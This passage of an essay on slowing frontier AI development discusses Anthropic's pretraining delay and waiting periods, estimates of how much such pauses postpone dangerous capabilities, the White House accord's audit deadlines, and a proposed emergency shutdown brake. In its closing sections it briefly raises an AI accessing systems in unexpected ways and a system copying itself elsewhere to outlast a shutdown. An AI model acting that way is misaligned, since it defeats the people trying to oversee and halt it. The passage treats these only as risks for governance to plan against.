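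A secret government program would also keep out many of the people who might notice mistakes, as the Manhattan Project did. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a national program to win the race could convince other countries that they must race too. The German bomb program that the United States feared never got very far, but China would have a real, openly declared American AI project to fear.

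The comparison has some merit. A government could make competing American companies work together, which would remove one reason to cut corners. It could also protect their models better from foreign spies. Both would help create the lead time that Plan B requires. But officials might spend the extra time building more powerful systems instead of making existing ones safer.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

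In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are so close together.

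In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic continued its other research, so its staff could keep looking for better methods while they waited.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. They too used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

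| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day period |

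The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each successive model. But during each wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time.

These estimates measure how long the danger is postponed, which is only part of a delay's value. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the benefit could be much greater than that of dangerous AI arriving three days later. The value of the delay depends mainly on what the staff accomplish, and outsiders have little information about this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would use its computers for a later stage of training,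 as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would probably expose it.

Some critics think slowing AI development is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometers per hour to 85. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

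Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China still insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan accounts for the danger from China, but it depends on knowing how far ahead the United States is, and American officials badly overestimated Soviet progress in some cases and badly underestimated it in others. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, allows for a more gradual start and suggests that domestic rules might have to come before an international agreement.

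### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

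The original accord had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to several, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
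| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls should help ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face break-in. The short deadlines also make it easy to see whether a company has formed a team or hired an auditor.

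They reveal much less about whether the auditor is any good. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies choose and presumably pay them, a conflict of interest that NASA's safety offices also had. None of the dated commitments lets an auditor stop a release. An auditor with full access could still find faults that the company missed, as NASA's inspectors did at North American Aviation, but managers would decide what to do about them.

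### An emergency brake

Rob Wasinger, a former official in the first Trump administration, and Jianli Yang, a human rights activist, want the government to prepare in case these controls fail. They propose that Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, design a last-resort defense with three parts. A national warning system would combine mandatory incident reports, independent monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. The government could also order data centers to shut down in an emergency, and it could cut American networks off from a dangerous AI system abroad.

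Wasinger and Yang propose "one well-guarded emergency brake" as an alternative to detailed regulation, with few other limits on developers. Data centers have backup generators, which their operators would have to be able to switch off when the electricity was cut. Advanced chips might also need hardware that could report their location and disable them when the law required it. An emergency order would need strong evidence and quick independent approval, and would expire automatically. Courts and Congress would then review it.

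The proposal's best feature is that Congress would set the rules before an emergency. Conditions set in advance helped the Soviet commission cancel Soyuz 2, while the swine flu program had no such conditions. Whistleblower protection would also help people like Thomas Baron, the Apollo inspector who lost his job after complaining.

But an emergency brake works only if someone notices the danger in time. Wasinger and Yang would require proof of an imminent threat to human survival, and they accept that such a threat could develop within hours. OpenAI took nearly two months to act on the warnings from its hacking tests, and more than a week to shut down every version of the models involved. A government would have to do this across many companies, perhaps against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. A shutdown mechanism in every advanced chip would also give hackers an attractive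 target.

The brake could also encourage recklessness, as an unreliable missile defense could. If officials believe they can always switch a system off, they may let companies build more dangerous ones. Regular drills would help officials find out how well the shutdown works. Data center operators could practice on a few buildings at a time, after moving essential services elsewhere, while an outside team timed the shutdown and looked for machines still running.
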